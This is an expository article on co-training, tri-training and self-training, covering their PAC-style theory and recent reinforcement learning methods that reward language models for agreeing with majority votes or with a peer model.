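# Co-training, tri-training and rewards from agreement between language models

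## Training on unlabeled data with labels supplied by models

Co-training and tri-training are machine-learning methods in which separate learners label unlabeled data for each other. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell published co-training in 1998, and tri-training followed in 2005. Both start from a small set of examples that people have labeled correctly, and theorists have found conditions under which exchanging labels improves the learners. Recent work on language models uses a similar exchange without the correct labels, rewarding a model when its answer matches another model's.

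Most of the classical work concerns classification, which means assigning each example to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. A learning algorithm builds a classifier from labeled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct classes. The classifier's error rate on examples not used in training measures its success. Inputs are usually plentiful, but labels are slow to produce because a person has to assign each one. Yarowsky reported in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) that hand-tagging 37,232 occurrences of ambiguous English words had taken three years.

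### Self-training

*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes semi-supervised learning as learning from a small labeled set and a much larger unlabeled one, under the basic assumption that two examples in the same dense region should belong to the same class. If so, a learner can use the unlabeled examples to find where the dense regions end, and a boundary drawn through the sparse gaps between them will misclassify few examples. If the classes have nothing to do with how the inputs cluster, unlabeled data cannot help, and researchers have documented tasks on which it made no difference.

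Self-training is one of the oldest methods of this kind. An algorithm first trains a classifier on the seed labels, the small correctly labeled set. The classifier then predicts classes for the unlabeled examples, and the algorithm accepts the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Each accepted prediction becomes a pseudo-label, which later training treats as correct. The algorithm retrains on both seed labels and pseudo-labels, and repeats the cycle until no unlabeled examples remain or no prediction exceeds the threshold. Amini and colleagues point out that accepting every prediction in the first round would yield a classifier that performs exactly like the first one. A low threshold admits more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that the classifier learned from few examples.

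Yarowsky's task was to decide which sense an ambiguous word has in a sentence, for instance whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. The corpus contained 7,538 occurrences of "plant". Yarowsky chose one seed word per sense, "life" and "manufacturing", and labeled every occurrence that had a seed word nearby. This labeled 82 occurrences as living things and 106 as factories, and left 98 percent unlabeled.

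The algorithm used these 188 examples to build a list of clues, which were neighboring words or phrases, ranked by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two senses given each clue. It gave each occurrence the sense of the highest-ranking clue in its context and ignored the rest. The first list already contained "animal" as a sign of the living sense, because "animal" often stood near "plant life". The algorithm could then label occurrences with "animal" but without "life", and these supplied further clues. By the end, "plant growth" and "car" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list. The algorithm also relied on an ambiguous word almost always keeping the same sense within one document (99.8 percent of the time in Yarowsky's data), so it could use confident labels to label or relabel uncertain occurrences in the same document.

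Averaged over twelve words, self-training reached 96.5 percent accuracy, against 96.1 percent for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-tagged data. However, only self-training used the one-sense-per-document rule. Without that rule it scored 95.5 percent, still a strong result for a method that needed a few minutes of human work per word.

Yarowsky also described how the cycle can go wrong. Most early mistakes disappeared because an example went back to the unlabeled pool if its confidence later fell below the threshold. But some strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class", because once a misleading clue has been used to label enough examples, those examples count as evidence for it. The method did worst on "sake" (benefit, or the Japanese drink). Starting from two seed words, it labeled 59.6 percent of occurrences correctly, while always guessing the more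 common meaning would have been right for 82.8 percent. Seeds taken from dictionary definitions raised the method's accuracy to 95.8 percent, so the starting labels had caused the problem, and later rounds did not correct it.

Neural networks have the same weakness, which Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. The network fits its own incorrect pseudo-labels, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labeling with 4,000 labeled images gave an error rate of 11.4 percent. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which lowers the network's confidence, cut this to 7.2 percent. With only 500 labeled images, the error rate was 32.1 percent even with blending, so Arazo and colleagues also put a minimum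 number of correctly labeled images into every training batch, which is possible only when some seed labels are available.

Theorists often state guarantees for learning methods in "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form. A PAC guarantee means that, given enough examples, the learner will with probability at least 1 − δ produce a classifier whose error rate is at most ε, where δ and ε are the tolerable chance of failure and the tolerable error rate. In the simplest textbook case, the learner chooses among H candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any that fits all its training examples. Then (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε labeled examples are enough, or 231 for a thousand candidates with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. This calculation assumes that the labels are correct. Pseudo-labels can be wrong, so a guarantee for self-training or co-training needs a further condition on which examples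 get wrong labels.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

A language model generates an answer by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling several complete answers, called rollouts, and assigning each a reward according to a rule. It then updates the model's parameters to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics, a program usually extracts the final answer, compares it with the known correct one, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer is not rewarded separately.

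Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, single out Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its variants as the most prominent algorithms for this kind of training. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts on one question with each other. The quantity it computes for each rollout is the advantage, which *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) defines as

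advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. To keep updates small, clipping limits how much a large change in a token's probability can improve the objective, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and four rollouts end in 12, 15, 15 and 9. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, so the update pushes the model toward the reasoning that ended in 12 and away from the rest.

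Now suppose all four rollouts end in 12. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every difference from the mean is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and in practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) All four advantages are therefore zero, and the rewards provide no training signal. The same happens when all four answers are wrong, because every reward is then 0. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) observes that most rollouts on hard problems score 0, so the group provides little training signal. The training procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* stores only rollouts with nonzero advantage and waits until it has a full batch of them.

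### Rewards from agreement

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses a majority-vote reward and so doesn't need correct answers to the training questions. The method samples 64 rollouts per question, extracts their final answers and uses the most frequent one as the pseudo-label. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model on 32 of the rollouts. The model labels its own training data, as Yarowsky's classifier did, but it relies on what it learned in earlier training instead of seed labels, and it gives every question a pseudo-label even when the vote is close.

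In the example with the answers 12, 15, 15 and 9, 15 wins the vote. The rewards are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1. The update makes the one correct rollout less likely and the two wrong rollouts that answered 15 more likely.

The measured gains were still large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, went from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. It trained on each benchmark's questions without their answers, and it also improved on benchmarks whose questions it had not trained on. However, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 percent to zero on AIME. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but 17 on the hardest, a difference Zuo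 and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge. Higher scores do not by themselves prove that the votes were right, because, as Wang and colleagues note, earlier work reported improvements even with spurious rewards.

On AMC competition problems, the smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on single answers ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. That initial accuracy is a ceiling in traditional self-training, where the original model's vote sets the pseudo-labels once. Zuo and colleagues attribute the result partly to the method taking new votes as the model changes, so a better model produces better labels for its next update.

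Their other explanation, which they call the "lucky hit", is that a wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward, zero, to every rollout with a different wrong answer. The rollout ending in 9 is an example. Early in training on AIME 2024, the vote was correct on only 37 percent of questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's errors were scattered, and its most frequent answer made up just 16.6 percent of its predictions. This helps explain the success on hard problems, but the 92 percent figure somewhat overstates how good the rewards were, because on a question with a wrong pseudo-label, every rollout that gets a 1 is wrong and any correct rollout gets a 0.

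Taking more votes does not correct a wrong majority. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error: the sampled vote may differ from the model's most frequent answer, and that answer may itself be wrong. If the model's chance of a correct rollout differs from one half by at least γ, the first kind of error has probability at most exp(−2mγ²) with m rollouts, so it quickly becomes rare as m grows. When the most frequent answer is wrong, however, more rollouts make the vote less accurate. If a model answers correctly in 30 percent of its rollouts, a vote of five is right about 16 percent of the time, and a vote of 65 less than 1 percent of the time. Their PAC-style bound on the trained model's error therefore contains a term for the share of questions with a wrong majority, which extra rollouts do not reduce.

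*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training on majority votes can reinforce a wrong answer. If the answer is popular enough to earn the reward, its share of the vote grows over the following rounds. If that share reaches 100 percent, all rewards in the group are equal, so the advantages vanish and the reward can no longer change the answer. Filtering helps with close votes. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a model on machine-generated questions and discard those on which the two leading answers have similar vote shares, because their pseudo-labels could change if the answers were sampled again. But they write that a vote share "measures answer agreement, not correctness", and a question with a clear majority for a wrong answer can pass the filter.

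One model's votes don't show whether its most common answer is right, but a second model's votes might if that model errs on different questions. Co-training rests on this idea. Amini and colleagues describe it as a form of self-training in which each classifier learns from the other's predictions. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models with a peer-agreement reward, which rewards each model's rollouts for matching the majority vote of another model that shares none of its parameters. In the example, if the second model's majority answer is 12, the four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as if they were graded against the correct answer. If it is 15, both models share the wrong answer, and the update is as harmful as before.

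Whether the two learners can teach each other from unlabeled data therefore depends on how their errors are related. The classical theory includes several precise conditions on that relation, some much weaker than others, and proofs that meeting them is enough. Which of these conditions hold for language models?

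## Co-training with two views of each example

A web page is described both by its own text and by the text of links to it from other pages, which other people usually write. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) called such descriptions views and proposed training a separate classifier on each. For example, the phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it is a faculty member's home page, as does the phrase "my advisor" in a link to it. A program that starts with only the link phrase can collect the pages that such links point to, treat them as probable faculty pages, and learn which words are common on them. It can then use those words to find more faculty pages and learn new phrases from the links to them.

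Other kinds of data also have two views. Blum and Mitchell suggest using co-training to find the US president in television broadcasts, where one classifier could learn from the pictures and another from the sound. They also point out that Yarowsky's word-sense method uses the document that contains an ambiguous word as one view and the neighboring words as the other.

Co-training is meant to improve on self-training by using examples that are easy to classify in one view and hard in the other. For example, a faculty page may contain few words typical of faculty pages, but a link to it may read "my advisor". The link classifier can label this page with confidence, and the page classifier then learns from an example it could not have labeled reliably itself. In self-training, a classifier adds only examples it is already sure of to its training set.

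### The algorithm

Blum and Mitchell tested the method on the task of recognizing the home pages of university courses. A course home page counts as positive and any other page as negative. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with 12 seed labels, 3 positive and 9 negative, and a large set of unlabeled pages.
2. Draw 75 unlabeled pages at random to form a pool.
3. Train a page classifier on the labeled pages, using only the words on each page. Train a link classifier on the same labeled pages, using only the words in the links to each page.
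4. Let the page classifier choose the one page in the pool that it is surest is positive and the three that it is surest are negative. Let the link classifier do the same.
5. Add the chosen pages to the labeled set, each with the pseudo-label from the classifier that chose it.
6. Refill the pool with eight more random unlabeled pages and return to step 3. Stop after 30 rounds.

Both classifiers use naive Bayes, a simple method that ignores word order. It estimates from the labeled pages how common each class is and how often each word occurs in each class. To classify a new page, it assumes that words occur independently of each other within a class and multiplies the estimates for all the words on the page. It then compares the products for the two classes to get a probability for each class, which the algorithm uses to rank the pages in the pool.

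The ratio of one positive to three negatives roughly matches the data, in which 22 percent of pages were course pages. The classifiers chose from a small pool because earlier versions, in which they chose from the whole unlabeled set, gave worse results. Blum and Mitchell presume that a small pool forces the classifiers to choose pages that are more typical of the data.

After 30 rounds the labeled set contains 12 seed labels and up to 240 pseudo-labels, so up to about 95 percent of its labels come from the classifiers. The algorithm never withdraws a pseudo-label, whereas Yarowsky's method returned an example to the unlabeled pool when confidence in its label fell. Because the two classifiers share one labeled set, the link classifier learns from the page classifier's choices, as intended, but also from its own earlier choices, as in self-training.

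### The web-page experiment

The data were 1,051 hand-labeled pages from the computer science departments of Cornell and the universities of Washington, Wisconsin and Texas. In each of five runs, Blum and Mitchell set aside a random 263 pages for testing, drew the 12 seed labels from the rest, and hid the labels of the remaining 776 pages. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on the 12 seed labels alone. They also tested a combined classifier, which multiplies the probabilities from the page classifier and the link classifier. The table gives the error rates on the test pages, in percent, averaged over the five runs.

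| Classifier | Seed labels only | Co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Link text | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Combined | 11.1 | 5.0 |

Always answering "negative" would give an error rate of 22 percent, and training on 12 labels was enough to halve that before co-training began. Co-training then reduced the combined classifier's errors from about 29 pages per test set to about 13. The link classifier improved by only about two pages per test set. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express a good rule for recognizing course pages. Yet the page classifier, which took half of its pseudo-labels from the link classifier, ended with about half the link classifier's error rate.

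This test was small, with one collection of pages, one class to recognize and five random splits. Blum and Mitchell wrote that further experiments were needed to find out exactly what was responsible for the results. They compared co-training with training on labeled data alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from exchanging labels between views and how much a single classifier could have achieved with its own pseudo-labels. Later experiments made that comparison.

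### Views that have to agree

The theory's first assumption is view sufficiency, which means that either view alone would be enough to classify every example correctly, given enough labeled examples. Formally, an example is a pair (x1, x2), here the page text and the link text. A rule f1 gives the correct class from x1, a rule f2 gives it from x2, and each rule is in the set that the learner for that view can choose from. It follows that f1(x1) = f2(x2) for every example that can occur.

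Blum and Mitchell call a pair of rules compatible with the data if the two rules never disagree on an example that has a nonzero probability of occurring. The correct pair is compatible by assumption, but many incorrect pairs are not, and a learner can rule those out by finding unlabeled examples on which the two rules disagree. The more pairs it rules out, the fewer labels it needs to choose among the rest. Agreement cannot replace the seed labels entirely, because some incorrect pairs always survive, such as two rules that call everything positive and so never disagree.

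How much the unlabeled examples help depends on how the two views are correlated. Suppose a learner knows that a page without the word "course" is never a course home page. The link text for every unlabeled page without that word is then certain to be a negative example, which can be used to train the link classifier. If the two views were identical, every such link text would also lack the word "course", and the link classifier would learn only the rule already known.

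Blum and Mitchell picture the data as a bipartite graph, a network with two groups of nodes in which every connection, or edge, runs from one group to the other. Each possible page text is a node in one group, and each possible link text is a node in the other. An edge joins a page text to a link text if the two can occur together as one example. Two examples with the same page text must have the same class, because the page text alone determines it, and the same is true of link text. All examples connected by a chain of edges must therefore have the same class, so one correct label determines the class of all of them.

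Using the graph can greatly reduce the number of labeled examples needed. Suppose a learner only memorizes, and gives no answer when it cannot deduce a label. If it uses only the page text, and there are 1,000 equally likely texts, then after 12 labeled examples the next text will be new to it 98.8 percent of the time. Now suppose the learner can also use the graph, and all the positive examples form one connected part and all the negative ones another. If 22 percent of examples are positive, the learner fails to deduce the next label only when none of the 12 labeled examples came from the same part as the next one, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

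The learner has to discover the graph from unlabeled examples, but it does not need to see every edge. Blum and Mitchell consider N page texts and N link texts, with half of each positive and all pairs of the same class equally likely. There are N²/2 such pairs, but on the order of N log N random examples are enough to connect the texts within each class. For N = 1,000, there are 500,000 pairs, and about 10,000 unlabeled examples are usually enough.

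This argument works only if the same texts keep recurring. Real pages are long and nearly all different, so a graph of whole page texts would consist mostly of separate edges, and a label would not spread. Blum and Mitchell suggest thinking of x1 in this example as a small set of attributes of the page. For whole texts, a learner has to generalize from the words it has seen to new pages, and the guarantee for that case rests on a different argument, about learning when some of the labels are wrong.

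### Learning from randomly wrong labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, gave the first definition of random label noise in the PAC setting. They illustrate it with a customs officer who is learning to recognize smugglers by sight. During training, someone searches each traveler's luggage and reports whether the traveler is a smuggler. Each report is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the other reports and of who the traveler is. Learning is possible with enough examples for any η below one half, but at one half the reports contain no information.

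The method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, which are a share η of the total. A rule with true error rate d disagrees with a share η + d(1 − 2η). If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 20 percent of them all, and a rule that is wrong on 5 percent of examples disagrees with 23 percent. A wrong rule always disagrees with more labels on average, and a large enough sample shows the difference.

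Noise shrinks this difference, so more examples are needed. The earlier calculation for a thousand candidate rules gave 231 correctly labeled examples. With 20 percent noise and the same tolerances, Angluin and Laird's argument gives about 27,000.

The errors must be random for this to work. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with one in which an adversary supplies a share of the examples and labels them as harmfully as possible. Once that adversary controls 5 percent of the examples, no algorithm can reach an error rate of 5 percent on a very wide range of problems. Random errors partly cancel because they affect examples of every kind, while an adversary can put all the errors where they favor one wrong rule.

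Some algorithms fail even when the noise is random. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* considers learning a rule that requires several features to be present together. A standard algorithm starts by requiring every feature and drops any feature that is missing from a positive example. One negative example wrongly labeled as positive can make it drop a feature that the correct rule requires, and it never restores the feature. A safer algorithm estimates how often each feature is missing among positive examples, so a single example has little influence. The chapter proves that any set of rules that can be learned efficiently from such estimates alone can also be learned efficiently with random label noise at any rate below one half.

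Blum and Mitchell needed a slightly more general kind of label noise, with a separate rate for each class. Let a be the probability that a positive example gets a negative label, and b the probability that a negative example gets a positive label. They proved that any set of rules learnable with ordinary random label noise is also learnable with these two rates, provided that a + b < 1 and neither class is extremely rare. One rate can therefore be well above one half if the other is low enough.

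The proof makes the two noise rates equal by adding more noise. If a is the larger rate, the learner changes each negative label to positive with probability (a − b)/(1 + a − b). Some of these changes correct wrong labels and others introduce errors. Both classes then have the noise rate a/(1 + a − b), which is below one half exactly when a + b is below 1. If the learner does not know a and b, it can try every possible number of changes and compare the resulting rules on further examples.

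That comparison requires that neither class be extremely rare. Suppose 30 percent of the labels are positive, and that they fall at random. No amount of data can then show whether every example is positive and 70 percent of the labels are wrong, or every example is negative and 30 percent are wrong.

The same threshold appears in reinforcement learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO training with rewards of 0 or 1 that are sometimes wrong at random. They find that accuracy rises when the two error rates sum to less than 1 and collapses when they sum to more.

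### How a weak classifier can train a strong one

The main theorem links label noise to the two views. It uses conditional independence, which means that once the correct class of an example is known, one view tells nothing more about the other. For web pages, this says that among course home pages, the words on a page have no connection with the words in the links to it, and likewise among all other pages. In symbols, the probability of any page text given a particular link text equals its probability given only the class of that link text:

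Pr(x1 | x2) = Pr(x1 | f2(x2)),

and the same holds with the views exchanged. The views are still related overall, because both depend on the class.

Besides view sufficiency, the theorem has three requirements:

- The learner has a weakly useful predictor for one view. This is a rule that marks a non-negligible share of examples as positive, and the examples it marks are positive noticeably more often than examples in general.
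- The set of rules for the other view is learnable with random label noise.
- The two views are conditionally independent.

If these conditions hold, the learner can reach any desired accuracy in the second view from unlabeled examples alone. The seed labels are needed only to find the weakly useful predictor. Blum and Mitchell's example is the word "handouts" on a page, which would qualify if enough pages contain it and those pages are noticeably more likely to be course home pages.

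In the proof, the predictor's guesses from the page text serve as labels for the link text, and we calculate how often these labels are wrong. Let p be the share of pages that are course home pages, c the share that the predictor marks as positive, and q the share of those marked positive that are course home pages.

Pages that are both marked and positive make up a share qc of all pages. Since positive pages make up a share p, the predictor marks qc/p of them and misses the rest. The noise rate for positive pages is therefore

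a = 1 − qc/p.

Pages that are marked but negative make up a share (1 − q)c of all pages, and negative pages make up 1 − p. The noise rate for negative pages is therefore

b = (1 − q)c/(1 − p).

Adding the two and simplifying gives

a + b = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

The sum is below 1 whenever c is positive and q is greater than p, the two conditions that define "weakly useful". If c and q − p are both at least t, the sum is at most 1 − 4t², because p(1 − p) is at most one quarter.

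The last step uses independence. The predictor's guess depends only on the page text, which is independent of the link text among course home pages and among other pages. So the guess is wrong with probability a for course pages and probability b for other pages, regardless of the link text. For the second view, these errors are exactly random label noise with two rates that sum to less than 1, and by assumption the second learner can learn despite such noise.

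Suppose p = 0.5, q = 0.7 and c = 0.2, so that half the pages are course pages, the predictor marks a fifth of all pages, and 70 percent of those are course pages. Then a = 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 and b = 0.06/0.5 = 0.12, which sum to 0.84. In a thousand pages, the counts would be as follows.

| | Marked positive | Marked negative |
|---|---|---|
| Course home pages | 140 | 360 |
| Other pages | 60 | 440 |

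The predictor is right on 580 of the thousand pages, only slightly better than guessing. It misses 72 percent of the course pages, but its marks still contain usable information about links. Suppose the word "syllabus" appears in the links to 60 percent of course pages and 10 percent of other pages. Under independence, these percentages also hold within each cell of the table. The word appears in the links to 90 of the 200 pages marked positive, or 45 percent, and to 260 of the 800 pages marked negative, or 32.5 percent. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 12.5, but the word is still more common in links to pages marked positive, and the gap can be estimated more precisely with more unlabeled pages.

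Making the noise equal in both classes means changing 37.5 percent of the negative labels to positive, which leaves 45 percent of the labels in each class wrong. By Angluin and Laird's argument, choosing among a thousand rules with the same tolerances as before would then take almost a million examples. None of these examples needs a human label, which makes the theorem appealing for a task where pages are free but labels cost money.

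With the same numbers, a link classifier that fits the predictor's marks as closely as possible would call every page negative. That rule disagrees with only the 200 positive marks, while the correct rule disagrees with 420 marks. Blum and Mitchell avoid this problem by giving equal weight to the pages marked positive and the pages marked negative. Calling every page negative then disagrees with all of the positive marks and none of the negative ones, for a total of 1. The correct rule disagrees with 30 percent of the positive marks and 45 percent of the negative ones, for a total of 0.75. In the experiment, the numbers of positives and negatives added in each round handled this kind of weighting, and Blum and Mitchell report that performance was sensitive to it.

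They also showed that view sufficiency can fail to some extent if independence holds. Suppose the best page rule and the best link rule disagree on 10 percent of pages, half of them in each direction, and agree on "positive" for 45 percent and on "negative" for 45 percent. The predictor's marks are then somewhat noisier as labels for the link rule, and the sum of the two noise rates in the example rises from 0.84 to 0.872. This is still below 1, so learning only takes more data. In general, the method tolerates such disagreements as long as the two rules agree more often than chance would produce. (The precise condition is that the product of the two shares on which they agree exceeds the product of the two shares on which they disagree by some margin.)

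### Are a page and its links independent?

Without independence, the proof fails at its last step. Suppose that the 60 wrongly marked pages in the example are all laboratory pages, and that every link to them, and no other link, reads "lab". The overall noise rates are still 0.72 and 0.12, but "lab" appears in the links to 30 percent of the pages marked positive and none of the pages marked negative. The link classifier will learn to treat "lab" as an excellent sign of a course home page, and more unlabeled pages will only reinforce this. Labels like these resemble an adversary's more than random noise. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning*, write that the method "fails immediately" once independence holds only in part, because a weak first classifier may then mislabel some examples as badly as an adversary would.

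Blum and Mitchell thought independence somewhat plausible as a starting point for web pages, since the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they added that their own theorem could be read as showing that it is "perhaps not really so plausible after all". Under independence, any text found on course pages can occur with any link text that leads to course pages. All course pages then form a single connected part of the bipartite graph, and all other pages form another. The unlabeled data alone come close to revealing the correct classes, and the theorem shows that a learner needs only a slight hint to find them. Few real datasets can make the classes this easy to learn.

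Differences in topic alone are enough to violate the condition. A link that reads "operating systems" leads to a course page about operating systems more often than to one about logic, so its words give information about the page beyond the fact that it is a course page. This does harm when the page classifier's mistakes cluster on one topic, as they did with the laboratory pages, but it need not if the classifier makes mistakes equally often on every topic.

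The assumption that the two views are independent given the label is more plausible for some language data. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) consider a phrase and the sentence around it as the two views. The phrase's type, such as whether it names a person or a place, partly determines what can surround it. If a simple probabilistic grammar generated the sentences, a phrase and its surroundings would be exactly independent given the phrase's grammatical category. Dasgupta et al. still call the assumption "rather strong" and say it is at best approximately true in practice.

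Dasgupta and colleagues also object that the theorem has no apparent relationship to the algorithm Blum and Mitchell ran. In the proof, a fixed predictor for one view labels a large sample once, and a noise-tolerant learner for the other view trains on it. The algorithm instead runs for 30 rounds, each time adding a few confident labels to a set that both classifiers share. When the link classifier trains on a page it labeled itself, the label depends on the link text, so its errors are not random noise for that view, even if the views are perfectly independent. The theorem therefore does not explain the fall in error from 11.1 to 5.0 percent, although it shows that a classifier barely better than guessing can in principle train an accurate one. Blum and Mitchell left open how far the independence assumption could be relaxed.

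## Guarantees that need less than independent views

Two classifiers that have gone through co-training usually agree on most unlabeled examples. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, when the views are conditionally independent, this agreement is a sign that the classifiers are right. Conditional independence was Blum and Mitchell's strongest assumption, but their result holds for any two classifiers regardless of how they were trained, including those trained over many rounds. Later theorists weakened the independence assumption.

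### Disagreement as a limit on error

Suppose a page classifier and a link classifier are each wrong on 10 percent of the examples in each class, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of examples. In general, if the page classifier has error rate p1 and the link classifier p2, their disagreement rate is

p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1) = p1 + p2(1 − 2p1).

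The disagreement rate is never less than p1, the page classifier's error rate, as long as p1 is at most one half. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so if the two classifiers disagree on 18 percent of a large set of unlabeled pages, we know the page classifier is wrong on at most about 18 percent of them, provided it is better than guessing.

Two identical classifiers never disagree, whether they are wrong on 1 percent of examples or 40 percent, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues use information to explain why conditionally independent classifiers are different. Anything those classifiers have in common must come from the correct class, so if they agree often, they must reveal a lot about it. Identical classifiers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the correct class.

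The bound has side conditions. With two classes, two classifiers that are each wrong 90 percent of the time also disagree on 18 percent of examples, because each is the reverse of a classifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time. A few seed labels are enough to tell which version is right, and a majority of five picks it 99 percent of the time. Two classifiers that call every page negative never disagree, but reversing them doesn't make them useful. Sarkar and Haffari, in *Inductive Semi-supervised Learning with Applicability to NLP*, exclude such cases by requiring a classifier to give each of its two answers more often than the two classifiers disagree. If 22 percent of pages are course pages, the page classifier in the example answers "positive" on 27.6 percent of pages, which is enough. If only 5 percent are course pages, it answers "positive" on 14 percent, which is less than the 18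 percent disagreement, so the bound doesn't apply.

Dasgupta and colleagues' own theorem allows any number of classes, and it allows a classifier to give no answer when it is unsure. For each class i, take the unlabeled examples that the link classifier assigns to i and on which the page classifier gives some answer. Let D be the share of these on which the page classifier's answer is something other than i, and let s be an allowance for sampling error. When the page classifier answers on examples of class i, its error rate is then at most

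(D + s)/(1 − 2D − 2s),

provided the denominator is positive for every class. The classifiers must therefore agree on more than half of the examples in each group, with some room to spare. If D is 10 percent and s is 3 percent, the bound is 0.13/0.74, or 17.6 percent. (With several classes, the classifiers may also have swapped the classes' names in some consistent way, which again takes a few labels to detect.)

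The allowance s depends on how complicated the classifiers are, because the guarantee covers every pair an algorithm might have picked after looking at the data. If each classifier takes 100 bits to write down, reducing s to 3 percent with 99 percent confidence requires about 80,000 unlabeled examples for each of two classes. For two classifiers fixed in advance, that number is about 3,300.

Letting a classifier abstain makes the bound more useful. A classifier might answer only 1,000 of a million examples and always be right when it does. If it had to guess on the rest, its error rate would be 49.95 percent, which is hard to tell from pure guessing even with a million examples. The theorem bounds its error only on the examples it answers, so it can show that the classifier is accurate on those. This partly justifies co-training's use of only confident labels.

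For the bound to hold for two language models, a mistake by one must not make a mistake by the other more likely among questions with the same correct answer. This is a strong assumption for models that read the same question, since a hard question is often hard for both.

### How many errors two learners can share

Abney (2002) showed in *Bootstrapping* that the bound still holds when there is limited dependence between the classifiers' answers. Sarkar and Haffari point out that independent views guarantee independent answers, but answers can also be independent, or nearly so, when the views are not.

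Abney measures dependence separately within each class. Suppose we learn what the page classifier answered on an example whose class we already know. The dependence d is the amount by which this changes the probabilities of the link classifier's answers. (Precisely, it is half the sum of the absolute changes, over all combinations of the two classifiers' answers.) Under independence d is zero. With error rates p1 and p2 below one half, the condition is

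d ≤ p2(1 − 2p1)/(2p1(1 − p1)).

With two classes, let b be the share of the class's examples that both classifiers get wrong. Then d equals |b − p1p2|/(p1(1 − p1)), and when the classifiers share more errors than chance would produce, the condition reduces to b ≤ p2/2. So the page classifier may also be wrong on at most half of the examples that the link classifier gets wrong. The disagreement rate gives a direct check, since it equals p1 + p2 − 2b, which is at least p1 exactly when b ≤ p2/2.

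For two classifiers that are each wrong on 10 percent of examples, the possibilities look like this:

| Both wrong | Disagreement rate | Is it at least the error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | Yes, just |
| 8% | 4% | No |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0% | No |

This requires much less than independence. When the page classifier is wrong, the link classifier may be wrong half the time, five times its usual rate of 10 percent. The condition allows less dependence between weaker classifiers. If both have error rates of 40 percent and are independent, each is wrong on 40 percent of the other's errors, and the limit is still 50 percent.

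Nobody can check the condition from unlabeled data. A disagreement rate of 4 percent could come from two classifiers that are each wrong on 2 percent of examples and never on the same ones. It could also come from the pair in the third row of the table, which are wrong five times as often. Telling the two pairs apart requires enough correctly labeled examples to count shared errors.

Diakonikolas and colleagues assume a related condition on the views themselves. Within each class, the two views must be independent for a share λ of the examples and can be related in any way for the rest. If two classifiers disagree on less than a share ε of examples, the pair is within 4ε/λ of one of four labelings: the correct one, its exact reverse, all positive or all negative. A few labeled examples can rule out the last three. With λ = 0.5, a disagreement rate of 1 percent then leaves an error rate of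 at most 8 percent. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 40 percent, so strongly dependent views need almost perfect agreement to guarantee a low error rate.

They also use disagreement to choose which examples a person should label. Where the classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the algorithm requests the correct label and corrects the mistaken classifier. If the classifiers make only a limited number of mistakes before learning the right rule, the number of labels needed doesn't depend on how accurate the final result has to be.

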